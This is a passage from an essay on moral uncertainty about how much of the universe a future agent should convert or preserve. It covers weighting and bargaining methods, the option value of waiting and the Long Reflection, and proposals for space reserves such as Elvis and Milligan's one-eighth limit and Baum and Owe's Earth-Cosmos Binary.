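As the agent preserves more, the first term falls at a constant rate of 0.8. The second rises at a rate of 0.1/√p, which is very high when almost nothing is preserved and falls as the reserve grows. The two rates are equal when √p = 1/8, so the best share to preserve is 1/64, or about 1.6%. Of the 10^13 stars in Bostrom's supercluster, the agent would leave about 156 billion alone.

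The less likely view gets a reserve here only because the first stars preserved add much more value under that view than they remove under the other. If preservation had linear value, so that the outcome was worth p under that view, the total would be 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p. Every star preserved would lower the total, so the best share to preserve would be 0. If the credence in preservation then rose past one half, the best share would jump to 100%.

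Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, count this tendency towards extremes against the method. Whether it is a fault depends on why someone wants a compromise. If they think the first reserves matter most, they don't hold the linear view, and they already get a reserve under the method. If they do hold the linear view, every star they preserve goes to the less likely cause, and it is hard to say why preserving the fifth star would be more worthwhile than preserving the five-millionth. Their remaining reason to compromise is a feeling that a view with a one in five chance of being right should get something.

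### Views with no common scale

The calculation scored both views from 0 to 1, which assumes that saving the whole universe matters as much on one view as converting it does on the other. Neither view implies this. A view can determine how the difference in value between two options compares with the difference between two others, but multiplying all its values by ten gives numbers that describe the same view equally well.

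MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with total and average utilitarianism. If an agent assumes that the two views agree about the stakes in a world with one person, the total view will determine nearly every real choice about population. If it assumes instead that they agree in a world of 10^100 people, the average view will determine those choices.

The same thing happens with the stars. Suppose the agent assumes that preserving the first 1% of the universe matters equally on both views. Doing so lowers value by 0.01 on the conversion view and raises it by 0.1 on the preservation view, so the agent multiplies the conversion values by ten. Multiplying them by k changes the best share to preserve to 1/(64k²), which is about 0.016% when k is ten. If the agent instead assumes that preserving the last 1% matters equally on both views, the gain on the preservation view is only about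 0.005, so it halves the conversion values and preserves about 6.2%. Both assumptions look reasonable, but the second preserves about 400 times as much as the first.

If there is no fact about how two views compare, MacAskill and colleagues propose giving them equal influence by rescaling their values to equal variance. The variance is the average squared distance of a view's values from their mean. A view on which all options are equally good has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures how far a view is from that. If every share from 0 to 1 counts equally, the variance is 1/12 for the conversion view and 1/18 for the preservation view. Dividing each view's values by its standard deviation increases the relative weight of preservation by a factor of √1.5. The best share rises from 1/64 to 1.5/64, about 2.3%.

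This method's answer depends awkwardly on which options are available, even ones the agent would never take. Suppose somebody rules out preserving more than 10% of the universe. Across the remaining shares, the variances are 1/1200 and 1/180, and the same calculation gives a reserve of about 0.23%. That is a tenth of the earlier 2.3%, which the agent could still have chosen.

MacAskill and colleagues know that their method can behave like this. They tentatively prefer to compare the views across only the available options. Comparing them across every conceivable option would prevent the problem, but nobody could say what all those options are or how to weight them. They also think that many views do have a common scale. They treat a version of the conversion view with ten times the stakes as a separate moral view, and the agent has to judge how likely each version is by the usual methods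 of ethics, such as testing it against particular cases. That makes the question meaningful, but it means the agent must also consider versions with enormous stakes.

### When one view's stakes swamp the rest

If the conversion view's stakes are 1,000 times larger, the total becomes 800(1 − p) + 0.2√p, which is highest at √p = 1/8,000. The best share to reserve is then about 1.6 in 100 million, or about 156,000 of the supercluster's stars. This reserve is a million times smaller than before because the best share falls with the square of the stakes. If the stakes were 400,000 times larger than they were originally, the reserve would be less than one star.

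The high-stakes version can dominate even if the agent thinks it is unlikely. Suppose the agent gives that version a credence of 0.01 and the original conversion view 0.79. The combined weight on conversion is 0.79 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.79, and the best share falls from 1.6% to less than 0.01%. Domination can also favour preservation. If the preservation view's stakes were only eight times larger than in the original example, the agent would convert nothing.

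*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a woman who is almost sure that insects can't feel, but has read that about 10^19 of them are alive at any time. She decides to devote nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering. Many people would call this fanatical, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't certain that it is a mistake, partly because rules that avoid it have problems too. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has shown that any such rule either requires turning down some extremely good gambles because their chance of success is slightly lower than the alternative's, or ranks options inconsistently from one choice to another.

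MacAskill and colleagues reply that the difficulty also arises with uncertainty about facts. For example, someone who gives a tiny probability to an infinitely good heaven faces it, and whatever solves one case will probably solve the other. This fairly defends their method against its rivals, but it doesn't help an agent that has to divide the stars before anyone has found the solution. Such an agent can at most test how much of its plan depends on a credence that nobody could defend to within a factor of ten.

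Rescaling to equal variance prevents this kind of domination, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 1,000 and the reserve stays at 2.3%. But it would also cancel the factor if conversion really did matter 1,000 times more.

### Striking a bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a method that needs no common scale. The agent imagines that each view has a negotiator and works out what deal the negotiators would strike, using a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash, adapted to unequal credences. For each option, the agent takes each negotiator's gain over a fallback (what that negotiator would get if the talks failed), raises it to the power of the agent's credence in that negotiator's view, and multiplies the results. The agent then chooses the option with the highest product.

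If both get nothing when they fail to agree, the product is (1 − p)^0.8 × (√p)^0.2. Its logarithm, 0.8 ln(1 − p) + 0.1 ln p, is highest when 0.8/(1 − p) = 0.1/p, which gives p = 1/9, or about 11%.

This share, 1/9, is about seven times the credence-weighted answer of 1/64 because the product depends on proportional gains and losses. Moving from 1/64 to 1/9 reduces the conversion negotiator's value by about a tenth, while the preservation negotiator's value rises from 0.125 to 0.333. Multiplying also prevents the view with higher stakes from dominating. If the conversion values were 1,000 times larger, every product would be 1,000 times larger too, so the best share would stay the same.

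Another possible fallback is a lottery in which each view decides everything with probability equal to its credence. The agent would convert the whole universe with probability 0.8 and preserve it with probability 0.2, so the conversion negotiator's expected value is 0.8 and the preservation negotiator's is 0.2. The conversion negotiator then refuses any reserve above 20%, and the preservation negotiator refuses any below 4%, because √0.04 = 0.2. Between those limits the product is (0.2 − p)^0.8 × (√p − 0.2)^0.2. Writing s for √p, the product is highest when 0.8/(0.2 − s²) = 0.1/(s² − 0.2s), which gives s ≈ 0.262 and p ≈ 7%. The reserve is smaller than before because the lottery leaves the conversion negotiator much better off if bargaining fails.

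| Method | Preservation worth √p | Preservation worth p | Worth √p, conversion stakes × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence-weighted value | 1.6% | 0 | 1.6 in 100 million |
| Equal variance, all shares counted equally | 2.3% | 0 | 2.3% |
| Bargaining, fallback of nothing | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Bargaining, fallback of a lottery | 7% | 20% | 7% |

A real negotiator's fallback is whatever would happen if they walked away, but these negotiators are imaginary, so nobody can look up theirs. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest, as one option, that failure could mean doing nothing. If that leaves every star alone, the preservation negotiator already has everything they want and will refuse any deal, so the agent preserves 100%. If machines are already converting the stars and failure means letting them continue, the agent preserves nothing. Because the method can give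 any answer from 0 to 100% depending on the fallback, the agent still has to answer the moral question when it chooses one.

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) sets a more definite starting point by giving each view a share of the agent's resources in proportion to its credence. The negotiators may then trade. In the example, the preservation negotiator would start with 20% of the universe as a reserve and keep it at that size, because no other share would be better for both sides. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses the same kind of division for a donor who would give 60% of her earnings to global health charities. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already use something like it to distribute billions of dollars. Its popularity shows that people find it fair, but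 an agent can't treat a theory unfairly, because fairness is owed to people.

Newberry and Ord replace the negotiators with a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence. The 80 delegates for conversion and the 20 for preservation bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. They therefore expect a lottery if they can't agree, and any reserve between 4% and 20% is better for both groups than that lottery. In fact, the parliament adopts whichever option gets the most votes, so a small party can never win by luck. The delegates mustn't know this, because the 80 would then have no reason to concede anything.

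The results of both methods also depend on how many decisions are considered together. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a million dollars to help local homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. She is evenly split between two moral views. The donation matters far more on one view, and the killing matters far more on the other. If she bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over both together, she should let the two die and donate the money to reduce extinction risk, which nearly satisfies both views.

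A similar trade is possible between a preservation view that puts most weight on Earth and a conversion view that puts most weight on distant galaxies, and some proposals for dividing space resemble one. That is a good reason to settle forests and stars in a single bargain. But an agent can't put every decision it will ever make into one negotiation, and the result depends on which decisions it includes. Making decisions separately can also lead to circular choices. Newberry and Ord admit that with three equally likely views, a parliament could choose a forest over a farm, the farm over a mine, and the mine over the forest.

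Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, when both views are linear, Nash's solution treats preserving 20% of the universe as no better than a 20% chance of preserving all of it. People who want to split a budget between two causes usually don't want to toss a coin for the whole sum, and someone who wants a few wild galaxies to survive has even less reason to accept an 80% chance of losing every one. With the √p view, the certain reserve wins, because the preservation negotiator values it at about 0.45 and the gamble at only 0.2. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively preferred weighing values by credence, but in the abstract of the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave open whether bargaining is better or worse than credence-weighting with rescaled views.

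### A view that accepts no share

All these reserves assume that, on the preservation view, saving half the universe is better than saving none. Suppose instead that the view counts any interference as total loss, so that the outcome is worth 1 if nobody converts anything and 0 otherwise. Partial reserves are then useless on both views. An agent that weighs the views by credence compares 0.8 for converting everything with 0.2 for converting nothing, so it converts everything. If the preservation view's stakes are more than four times those of the other view, it converts nothing.

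The answer under equal variance depends on how finely the agent divides its options. If it can preserve any whole percentage and gives each choice equal weight, it should convert everything. If it can choose in tenths of a percent, it should convert nothing, because full preservation is then a rarer exception on the preservation view and rescaling increases its value more. MacAskill and colleagues deal with such problems by giving each option a size, so that dividing one into identical parts doesn't change the answer. But someone still has to decide how large the option of full preservation is.

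Bargaining also fails, because if the negotiators get nothing without a deal, every certain outcome leaves one of them with no gain, and the product of their gains is zero. Only a gamble gives both an expected gain, and the solution is an 80% chance of converting the universe and a 20% chance of leaving it alone.

An absolute prohibition can have an even more extreme effect. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but gives 1% credence to a view on which lying is always wrong. If lying is infinitely bad on that view, even 1% credence is enough to rule out the lie. But Doug should also give some credence to an equally absolute duty to save the lives, and with infinities on both sides the calculation has no answer. Similarly, an agent that took seriously the view that touching any star is infinitely wrong would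 also have to consider the view that wasting one is infinitely wrong.

The agent could assume that absolute views only rank options and don't measure how wrong each one is. It could then score each option by how many others it beats on each view, and weight those scores by its credence in each view. No view could then contribute an infinite amount, but the agent would also ignore real differences in importance.

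A defender of wild places could avoid most of this by making the claim about each place separately. Someone may hold, as Katz might, that any interference ruins the planet where it happens, without holding that a mine on one planet ruins every other. Intact planets are then still worth having after others have been ruined, and dividing the universe becomes possible again.

### The case against hedging

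Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman argue that agents shouldn't hedge between moral views. They think an agent ought to do what the true view recommends, whatever its doubts. In the example, a 1.6% reserve is a mistake on both views, since one recommends 0% and the other 100%. It seems odd to call an action appropriate when the agent is certain it is wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case about a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the human produces 50 units of welfare, giving it all to the chimpanzee produces 100, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's and that it doesn't matter at all. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both views, but giving it all to either patient would recklessly risk a serious wrong.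 They add that Susan would be sensible to pay five dollars to learn what she would believe after long reflection, although on either view she could make the right choice without paying.

The case is persuasive but easy, because splitting the dose loses so little on either view. A 1.6% reserve also loses little on the conversion view, but on the preservation view it loses seven eighths of the possible value, so it is hardly a safe compromise.

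Weatherson also suspects hedgers of caring about the wrong thing, because a good person cares about the deer and the moss rather than about "doing right" in the abstract. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can care about both, and that somebody who is unsure whether moss matters can worry about the moss itself. They also point out that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. By the same reasoning, somebody could decide against terraforming Mars because it might be arrogant, and they would then need some way to weigh that risk against the good that terraforming might do.

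Weatherson also offers a comparison with self-interest. Bob can visit an art gallery for free on his way home. He won't enjoy the art, but he thinks there is a small chance that seeing beauty would be good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that readers agree because they imagine Bob giving up a more pleasant hour. If he could walk home by two equally easy routes, one of them past great buildings, even a small chance of benefit would be a reason to take that route. The same reasoning favours sparing a canyon when an equally useful plain lies next to it. An agent needs only a slight credence that the canyon has value, and needs no common scale for comparing the two views, because sparing the canyon loses nothing on the other view.

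Harman objects that sincerely believing a wrong act to be right doesn't excuse it, because the belief itself can show that a person cares too little about what makes the act wrong. If forests matter for their own sake, an agent that is 80% confident they don't may already be at fault, and a small reserve won't remedy that. MacAskill and colleagues answer that somebody who has honestly examined the arguments has done all that anyone can ask. That seems right about blame, but Harman's point is still a useful warning about the credences. Every method in the table takes the 0.8 as given, so if the agent reached that figure carelessly, the size of its reserve will be poorly justified too.

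The last objection is that an agent unsure about morality can also be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty, then unsure how to handle that, and so on in a regress. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can't keep doubting through infinitely many levels. They suggest moving up until the agent is no longer unsure and following the rule at that level. Their reply relies partly on human limits, which an AI may not share. They also note that any advice, even "deal with it however you see fit", applies to agents who doubt it. So at some point an AI would have to follow a procedure it had not justified to itself, and its designers would have to choose one knowing that the choice could set the reserve at nothing or at a fifth of the universe.

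## When is it better to wait than to convert?

An agent that doubts its own credences could put off the choice, because a converted place can't get its history back. If the agent leaves a canyon on Mars alone this century, it can still quarry the canyon in the next. If it quarries the canyon now and later regrets it, it can refill the hole, but Elliot would call the result a copy.

This asymmetry has exceptions. An engineer who counts only present qualities would think a good enough reconstruction undoes the damage. Starlight that nobody collects while the agent deliberates is also gone for good. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, depending on how much an effect would fade by itself and how much people could undo it if they tried. Felling a wood of common trees, for example, is more reversible than driving a moss extinct,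 because the wood may grow back.

### The extra value of an unmade decision

Economists have worked out the value of waiting in cases much like the forest above the town. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict development. Dasgupta (2017) restates their model in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*. The owner of a forest decides now whether to develop it. If she waits, she decides again later, when she knows what the forest is worth.

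Developing the forest now brings a net benefit of B₀ in the first period. In the second period, development brings a loss (Bₓ < 0) if the forest turns out to be precious, which has probability p, and a gain otherwise. The discount rate is r.

If the owner could undo the development, she would only need to check that B₀ is positive, since she could restore the forest if it proved precious. But if development is permanent, she should develop now only if

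B₀ + pBₓ/(1 + r) > 0.

The possible second-period gain doesn't appear in this condition because she can still get it by developing later. Developing early adds only the first-period benefit and the risk of being stuck with the loss. The extra hurdle, −pBₓ/(1 + r), is the option value of keeping the forest. This value doesn't depend on the owner being cautious, because the model assumes she cares only about the average result.

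Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, apply the idea to a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to create a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat survives. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefit of preserving the land at $0.763 billion and that of developing it at $3.111 billion. Even though development has a much higher expected benefit, the option value is still $0.328 billion. Developing the land now is justified only if it brings at least $0.328 billion more in the first period than preserving it.

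Fisher and Hanemann's result assumes that people learn equally fast whether or not they develop the land. That is reasonable for the corn, since the knowledge comes from studying the plant. It is less reasonable for space, where people may have to build some settlements to find out how well settlers' lives go. The result also covers only a choice between developing everything and developing nothing. An agent that could convert a few ordinary asteroids and leave the rest might learn a lot while giving up very little.

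Option value may also be small, and waiting has none if the owner would learn nothing from it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

### How long a wait is worth it?

The same reasoning can cover doubts about morality, if reflection can reduce them. Suppose that converting a place is worth 10 if the conversion view is right and −30 if the preservation view is right, and that leaving it alone is worth 0 either way. The agent has a credence of 0.8 in the conversion view and 0.2 in the preservation view. (These numbers assume that the two views share a common scale, which is often doubtful.)

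Converting now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so an agent that had to decide today would convert. If it could wait until it knew which view was right, it would convert only if the value was 10, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference of 6 is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's model, with p = 0.2, Bₓ = −30 and no discounting.

Reflection is unlikely to be perfect. Suppose it identifies the right view 70% of the time, whichever view that is. The agent then converts rightly with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and wrongly with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so waiting is worth 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 30 = 3.8. If reflection favours preservation, the agent should still be about 63% confident that conversion is right, but it should hold back because the possible loss is three times the possible gain.

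However, delay makes the later choice worth less. If it removes a fraction L of that value, waiting for full knowledge is better when 8(1 − L) > 2, or L is below 75%. With the 70% reflection, waiting is better when 3.8(1 − L) > 2, or L is below about 47%. This assumes that delay shrinks the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. If a late mistake would be just as bad as an early one, the 47% threshold falls to about 32%.

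How long the agent can wait depends on how fast value is lost. A town deciding about solar panels might discount the future by 4% a year. By Bostrom's figures, delaying the conversion of the stars loses only about a billionth of the total value per year.

| How often reflection is right | Value of waiting, before delay | Largest loss worth accepting | Longest wait for the town | Longest wait for the stars |
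|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 8.0 | 75% | 35 years | 750 million years |
| 90% | 6.6 | 70% | 30 years | 700 million years |
| 70% | 3.8 | 47% | 16 years | 470 million years |
| 57% | 2.0 | 0 | None | None |

Converting the stars could be delayed for an extremely long time, although by Bostrom's count each second of delay loses an astronomical number of lives. But the last row shows that an agent that acts on reflection does worse than one that converts immediately if the reflection is right less than about 57% of the time, so a long wait helps only if the reflection is good.

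### Ten thousand years of philosophy

Toby Ord, one of the philosophers behind the moral parliament, proposes waiting as a policy for all of humanity. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, he imagines that humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe and can then take its time to "reflect upon what we truly desire" before choosing a future. He calls this period the Long Reflection. The forum article *Long reflection* collects suggestions for its length, which range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to millions of years.

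In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), William MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without settling the stars in the meantime. He compares this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career, because civilization may last for billions of years. At a loss of a billionth of the total per year, waiting 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000.

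AI systems could help by supplying arguments and even creating new kinds of moral experience for people to learn from, but MacAskill wants people to keep the final say, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell very capable AIs to work out what is right and then do it, because that would give up the options the wait is meant to protect.

People may still disagree at the end of a long reflection. MacAskill hoped that if there is a correct moral view, well-informed people with enough time would converge on it, and said that if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that there is one. People who still disagreed could compromise by devoting different parts of the universe to different values. He has since become less hopeful. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), he considers it unlikely that future people will home in on the best outcome, and treats the long reflection as only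 one way to organize a society that can still steer towards it.

If reflection settles nothing, the agent can return to its original credences, having lost only a hundred-thousandth of the stars' value by waiting. Confident agreement on a wrong answer would be much worse. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists human flaws that may be hard to fix even with AI assistance or greater intelligence, including a tendency to be too optimistic about partial solutions. If people shared a blind spot, ten thousand years of debate might make them more certain without making them more accurate.

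Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could think well about morality in such isolation, since moral philosophy may need to respond to real situations. This seems right about questions such as how to live with new kinds of minds. Isolation is less of a problem for deciding whether to take Callisto apart, because people can study the moon and debate the question while it is still intact.

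### What can go wrong in the meantime

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, makes a different objection. People who worry most about suffering are often told to make sure humanity survives, since wise descendants can later decide not to colonize space if that would be bad. Gloor replies that a future run by careful and compassionate people needs the least help. He sees the danger in futures where events pass a point of no return before such people have any control. Likewise, keeping the option to convert a galaxy later is valuable only if whoever then controls the galaxy will choose well.

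A rival may also convert the stars first. Suppose an agent waiting for the 70% reflection could have prevented this by converting them itself. If the rival would use the stars equally well, losing them is no worse than having converted them immediately, so waiting still makes sense. But if the rival would fill them with unconscious machines, the result is worth nothing on the conversion view and −30 on the preservation view, for an expected value of −6. Waiting is then better only if the chance of the rival converting them first is below about 18%.

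Each side may therefore have a reason to hurry even if both would prefer to wait. Steer (2026), in *Today's space race could turn fatal*, describes the new competition to return to the Moon as highly political. Steer considers the Artemis II flight around the Moon primarily geopolitical, although an astronaut said beforehand that the crew was going "for all humanity".

Preventing a race for thousands of years would take a world authority much stronger than any that exists, and it might keep its power after it was no longer needed. Generations that had known only debate could come to see permanent restraint as normal. If ending the wait required near-unanimity, a small group could block it forever. In the example, even a 40% chance of permanent refusal would leave the wait worthwhile. But on Bostrom's figures, a one in 100,000 chance of permanent refusal loses as much expected value as the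 whole 10,000-year delay. So anyone planning a long reflection should worry much more about permanent refusal than about the delay itself.

A 10,000-year delay would reduce the total value gained from the stars by only a tiny fraction, but people alive today would lose everything they might have gained from them, so Bostrom gives speed more weight on person-affecting views. Waiting would conflict less with these people's interests if medicine and energy could keep improving while distant resources stayed untouched, and MacAskill hopes that people would end poverty before the long reflection began. Stocker questions whether anyone could sustain such a reflection without harming individuals or the environment.

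Waiting also allows some losses to continue. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where postponing action avoids spending that couldn't be recovered but allows warming to do damage that may be irreversible. In the forest, deer starve every winter while people decide whether to help them, and a fungus may kill the last of the rare moss before they decide. Choosing not to act is then as irreversible as choosing to build. The case for waiting is strongest on a lifeless moon, which has no animals to suffer and will still be there in a million years.

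### Putting off claims in space

The most detailed recent proposal for delay is MacAskill's, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He suggests postponing widespread settlement and mining in space and restricting claims on resources there. Governments could ban some uses or require approval from many countries. The restrictions could also take effect only at some trigger, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or when AI starts to improve itself very rapidly. A new treaty might bar claims on anything beyond the Solar System without international agreement, or allow spacecraft to leave it only for science. MacAskill thinks countries might accept such a clause with little resistance while the matter still seems remote.

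Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* adds that advocates could press for a shared reading of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty that clearly rules out taking resources by getting there first. The Guardian (2025) reported a related suggestion in an editorial: a system modelled on Antarctica's, in which people would need consent to use space resources but could extract water to survive. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan already have systems for licensing the use of space resources.

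MacAskill argues that countries could keep such agreements because they deal with one another repeatedly, and one side's restraint encourages the other's. Large projects in space would also be fairly easy to see. But repeated dealings discourage cheating only if the cheater has to deal with the others again. MacAskill warns that whoever captured most of the Sun's output would have a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, and could dominate everyone else without a war. A country that expected to gain that much power would have little reason to fear retaliation.

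MacAskill recommends that major new laws expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years, to keep a pause from becoming permanent. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements that helped bring in countries other than the United States. Periodic renewal would work well for a pause of a few decades, but a 10,000-year reflection would need 500 renewals. If each had a 99% chance of passing, the chance that all passed would be below 1%. A ban that renewed itself automatically would avoid this problem but be much harder to end.

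MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay. He expects that widespread settlement may happen only a few years after people realize it is coming, and that by default whoever seizes a resource first will keep it.

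## How much should be left, and where?

A treaty that only delays the settlement of space leaves open how much should stay unconverted afterward. A permanent reserve needs a size and a location, and the few people who have proposed one chose these for very different reasons.

### An eighth of the Solar System

*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes that while economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use at most one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. All generations would share the same eighth. The limit covers planets, moons, rings, comets and asteroids, but not the Sun, and perhaps not Jupiter, whose gravity may make its material too hard to extract. Recycled material would not count toward the limit.

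Elvis, an astronomer, and Milligan use iron to estimate when people would reach the limit:

1. The asteroid belt contains roughly 10^18 tonnes of iron. An eighth of that is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of 82 billion tonnes.
2. Since the early Industrial Revolution, iron use has grown by about 3.5% a year, which doubles it every 20 years.
3. Growing a millionfold takes about 20 doublings, since 2^20 is roughly 1.05 million. At 20 years each, that is 400 years.
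4. Three more doublings take the total from an eighth to a quarter, a half and then everything, so only 60 years remain.

The calculation assumes that space mining starts at about the scale of iron mining on Earth today. If miners began with Earth's 2016 output of 2.2 billion tonnes of ore, all of it iron, their total would pass the limit after about 420 years. Space mines produce nothing yet, so the real date would be later. Even the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, which may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, would add only about 60 years.

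The limit would still allow a lot of industry. By Elvis and Milligan's figures, an eighth of the belt's iron could make at least a million rings of girders, each as long as Earth's orbit. Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth because people tend not to notice exponential growth until the last few doublings, and because they think a society needs at least two doublings to stop safely. They rejected a sixteenth or less because a small error in the growth rate would make predictions that far ahead unreliable. This reason is odd, because the limit depends on how much has already been taken, and people can measure that without predicting anything.

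The principle is mainly about prudence. It rests on a duty to future people and aims to keep them from suddenly running out of materials. Elvis and Milligan would allow people to set the principle aside if growth stopped for good or could be reliably stopped. It therefore protects Callisto only as a side effect, and perhaps only for a time. Elvis has also given a reason closer to Rolston's view that lifeless worlds can matter for their own sake. Scharping reports in *Does Space Need Environmentalists?* that Elvis wants some places to stay untouched and thinks that being untouched is what makes them valuable.

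Advanced AI could make the warning far too short. If robots doubled the space economy every year, the last three doublings would take only three years. To keep 60 years of warning, people would have to stop 60 doublings before the end, when they had used about 10^-18 of the total, or roughly one tonne of the belt's iron. At that speed, no fixed fraction can both allow a useful amount of mining and give 60 years of warning. Elvis and Milligan also state a more general rule, that people shouldn't expand beyond the point at which a later generation could still stop safely. With growth this fast, that would mean limiting the speed of growth as well as the total, or making sure that the machines could stop within three years.

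### Which seven eighths?

People could use a quarter of one moon if they left a comparable moon alone, because the principle doesn't require them to spare seven eighths of every object. Elvis and Milligan would measure use by surface area on planets and large moons, and by mass in the asteroid belt. Regulators could count a tonne from the dwarf planet Ceres as two tonnes, to encourage miners to go elsewhere.

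Stripping the top three metres off the entire Moon for helium-3 would affect its whole surface but remove only about five millionths of its volume, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. Elvis and Milligan expect companies to press for the measure that suits them, but would rather accept some bad local results than give one central authority control of the Solar System.

A fraction also doesn't determine which places people keep. They could mine Valles Marineris and Saturn's rings, leave a huge amount of ordinary rubble and still obey the rule. The planetary parks that Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed for Mars in 2004 would protect particular places. Visitors could enter only along fixed routes or at set landing sites. They would have to sterilize the outside of their suits and vehicles, and remove their waste and spacecraft parts. Uncrewed craft couldn't land in a park,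 a ban that Elvis and Milligan question because robots would surely pollute less than people. According to Scharping, proposed sites include permanently dark craters on the Moon, the grooves of Phobos and the cliffs of Miranda, a moon of Uranus. Parks and a limit on the total would work well together, since parks can protect the landmarks and the limit can stop miners from using up everything between them.

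Someone would have to look at the candidate worlds before choosing which to leave unconverted. At about 15 planetary missions a decade, it would take some 130 years to visit each of the nearly 200 worlds large enough for gravity to have made them round.

If variety is what matters, a sample of each kind might be enough. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) imagine that the universe is about to vanish and that people can save three objects in an indestructible capsule. Nobody will ever see them. Baum and Owe would save a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups. That choice might only reflect a fondness for relics of civilization, so they repeat the test with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, imaginary objects known only to differ from one another. They would still save one of each.

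By this reasoning, the first ice moon in a reserve adds more than the second, and a fairly small set of reserves could capture most of the Solar System's variety. The size of that set depends on how finely people divide objects into kinds. Io and Callisto are so different that each could count as its own kind, and in enough detail every asteroid is unique.

For larger collections, Baum and Owe imagine a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible without affecting anything else. Given 100 possible types, they would prefer the box to hold 80 to 90 of them in unequal numbers rather than one of each, because they think a perfectly even collection has a monotonous overall pattern. Applied to reserves, this could mean letting 10 to 20 of every 100 kinds of world disappear so that others could be more common. They call the intuition tentative, and it seems better suited to a collection that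 somebody is creating than to one that already exists.

In a third experiment, Baum and Owe return to the cosmic genie and ask how much diversity should count against other values. One would use it only to break ties, and the other would give it a small weight. Diversity is therefore a reason to keep samples of nature, but a weak reason to keep most of it. It can even be a reason to convert nature, since turning one of many plain asteroids into something entirely new would add a kind of thing to the universe without removing one.

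### Keeping Earth and remaking the rest

Elvis and Milligan assume nobody can bring useful amounts of material from other stars. Baum and Owe propose the Earth-Cosmos Binary for a civilization that could convert the stars too. People would preserve Earth and some region around it for humans and other life from Earth. They would "radically optimize" everything else within reach, rearranging matter to produce as much moral value as possible. Baum and Owe leave open where the boundary should be, which values to optimize for and what people should do inside the preserved region.

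Baum and Owe's binary proposal is partly a response to what they call the Difficult Question. Should something better than humans in every morally relevant way replace them if all humans would die as a result? Many people think a better world is worth creating, but also that nobody should have to give up their own life and everyone they love for it. The proposal lets the superior beings have nearly everything while humans keep their home. Baum and Owe think the superior beings would give up very little, because even a reserve as large as the Milky Way would leave them almost all of the accessible universe.

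They also see the binary as a way to avoid war. People who fear replacement and people who want to optimize the cosmos might otherwise fight over whether to build the technology at all, in a world that still has nuclear weapons. The binary is also a hedge against an AI misunderstanding its orders. An AI told to maximize happiness might fill the cosmos with smiley faces, but Earth would still be valuable if the AI respected the boundary.

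A committed optimizer can object that Earth's matter would also do more good in another form. Baum and Owe admit that they can't definitively reject this, especially because they find the arguments against favouring one's own species "absolutely compelling". Others might ask why the two regions need to be separate, since superior beings could enjoy keeping humans and animals as pets. Baum and Owe reply that such beings might enjoy Earth even more as something like a wildlife preserve.

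The binary mainly preserves life on Earth, so it is less of a compromise for anyone who values lifeless places. Valles Marineris survives only if the preserved region includes Mars. One variant, which Baum and Owe call Indigenous Cosmic Cheese, would help by leaving reserves in the optimized region, like the holes in Swiss cheese, around places with their own life or some other special value. In another, different groups receive slices of the cosmos and optimize them for different values. Preservationists could presumably leave their slice alone.

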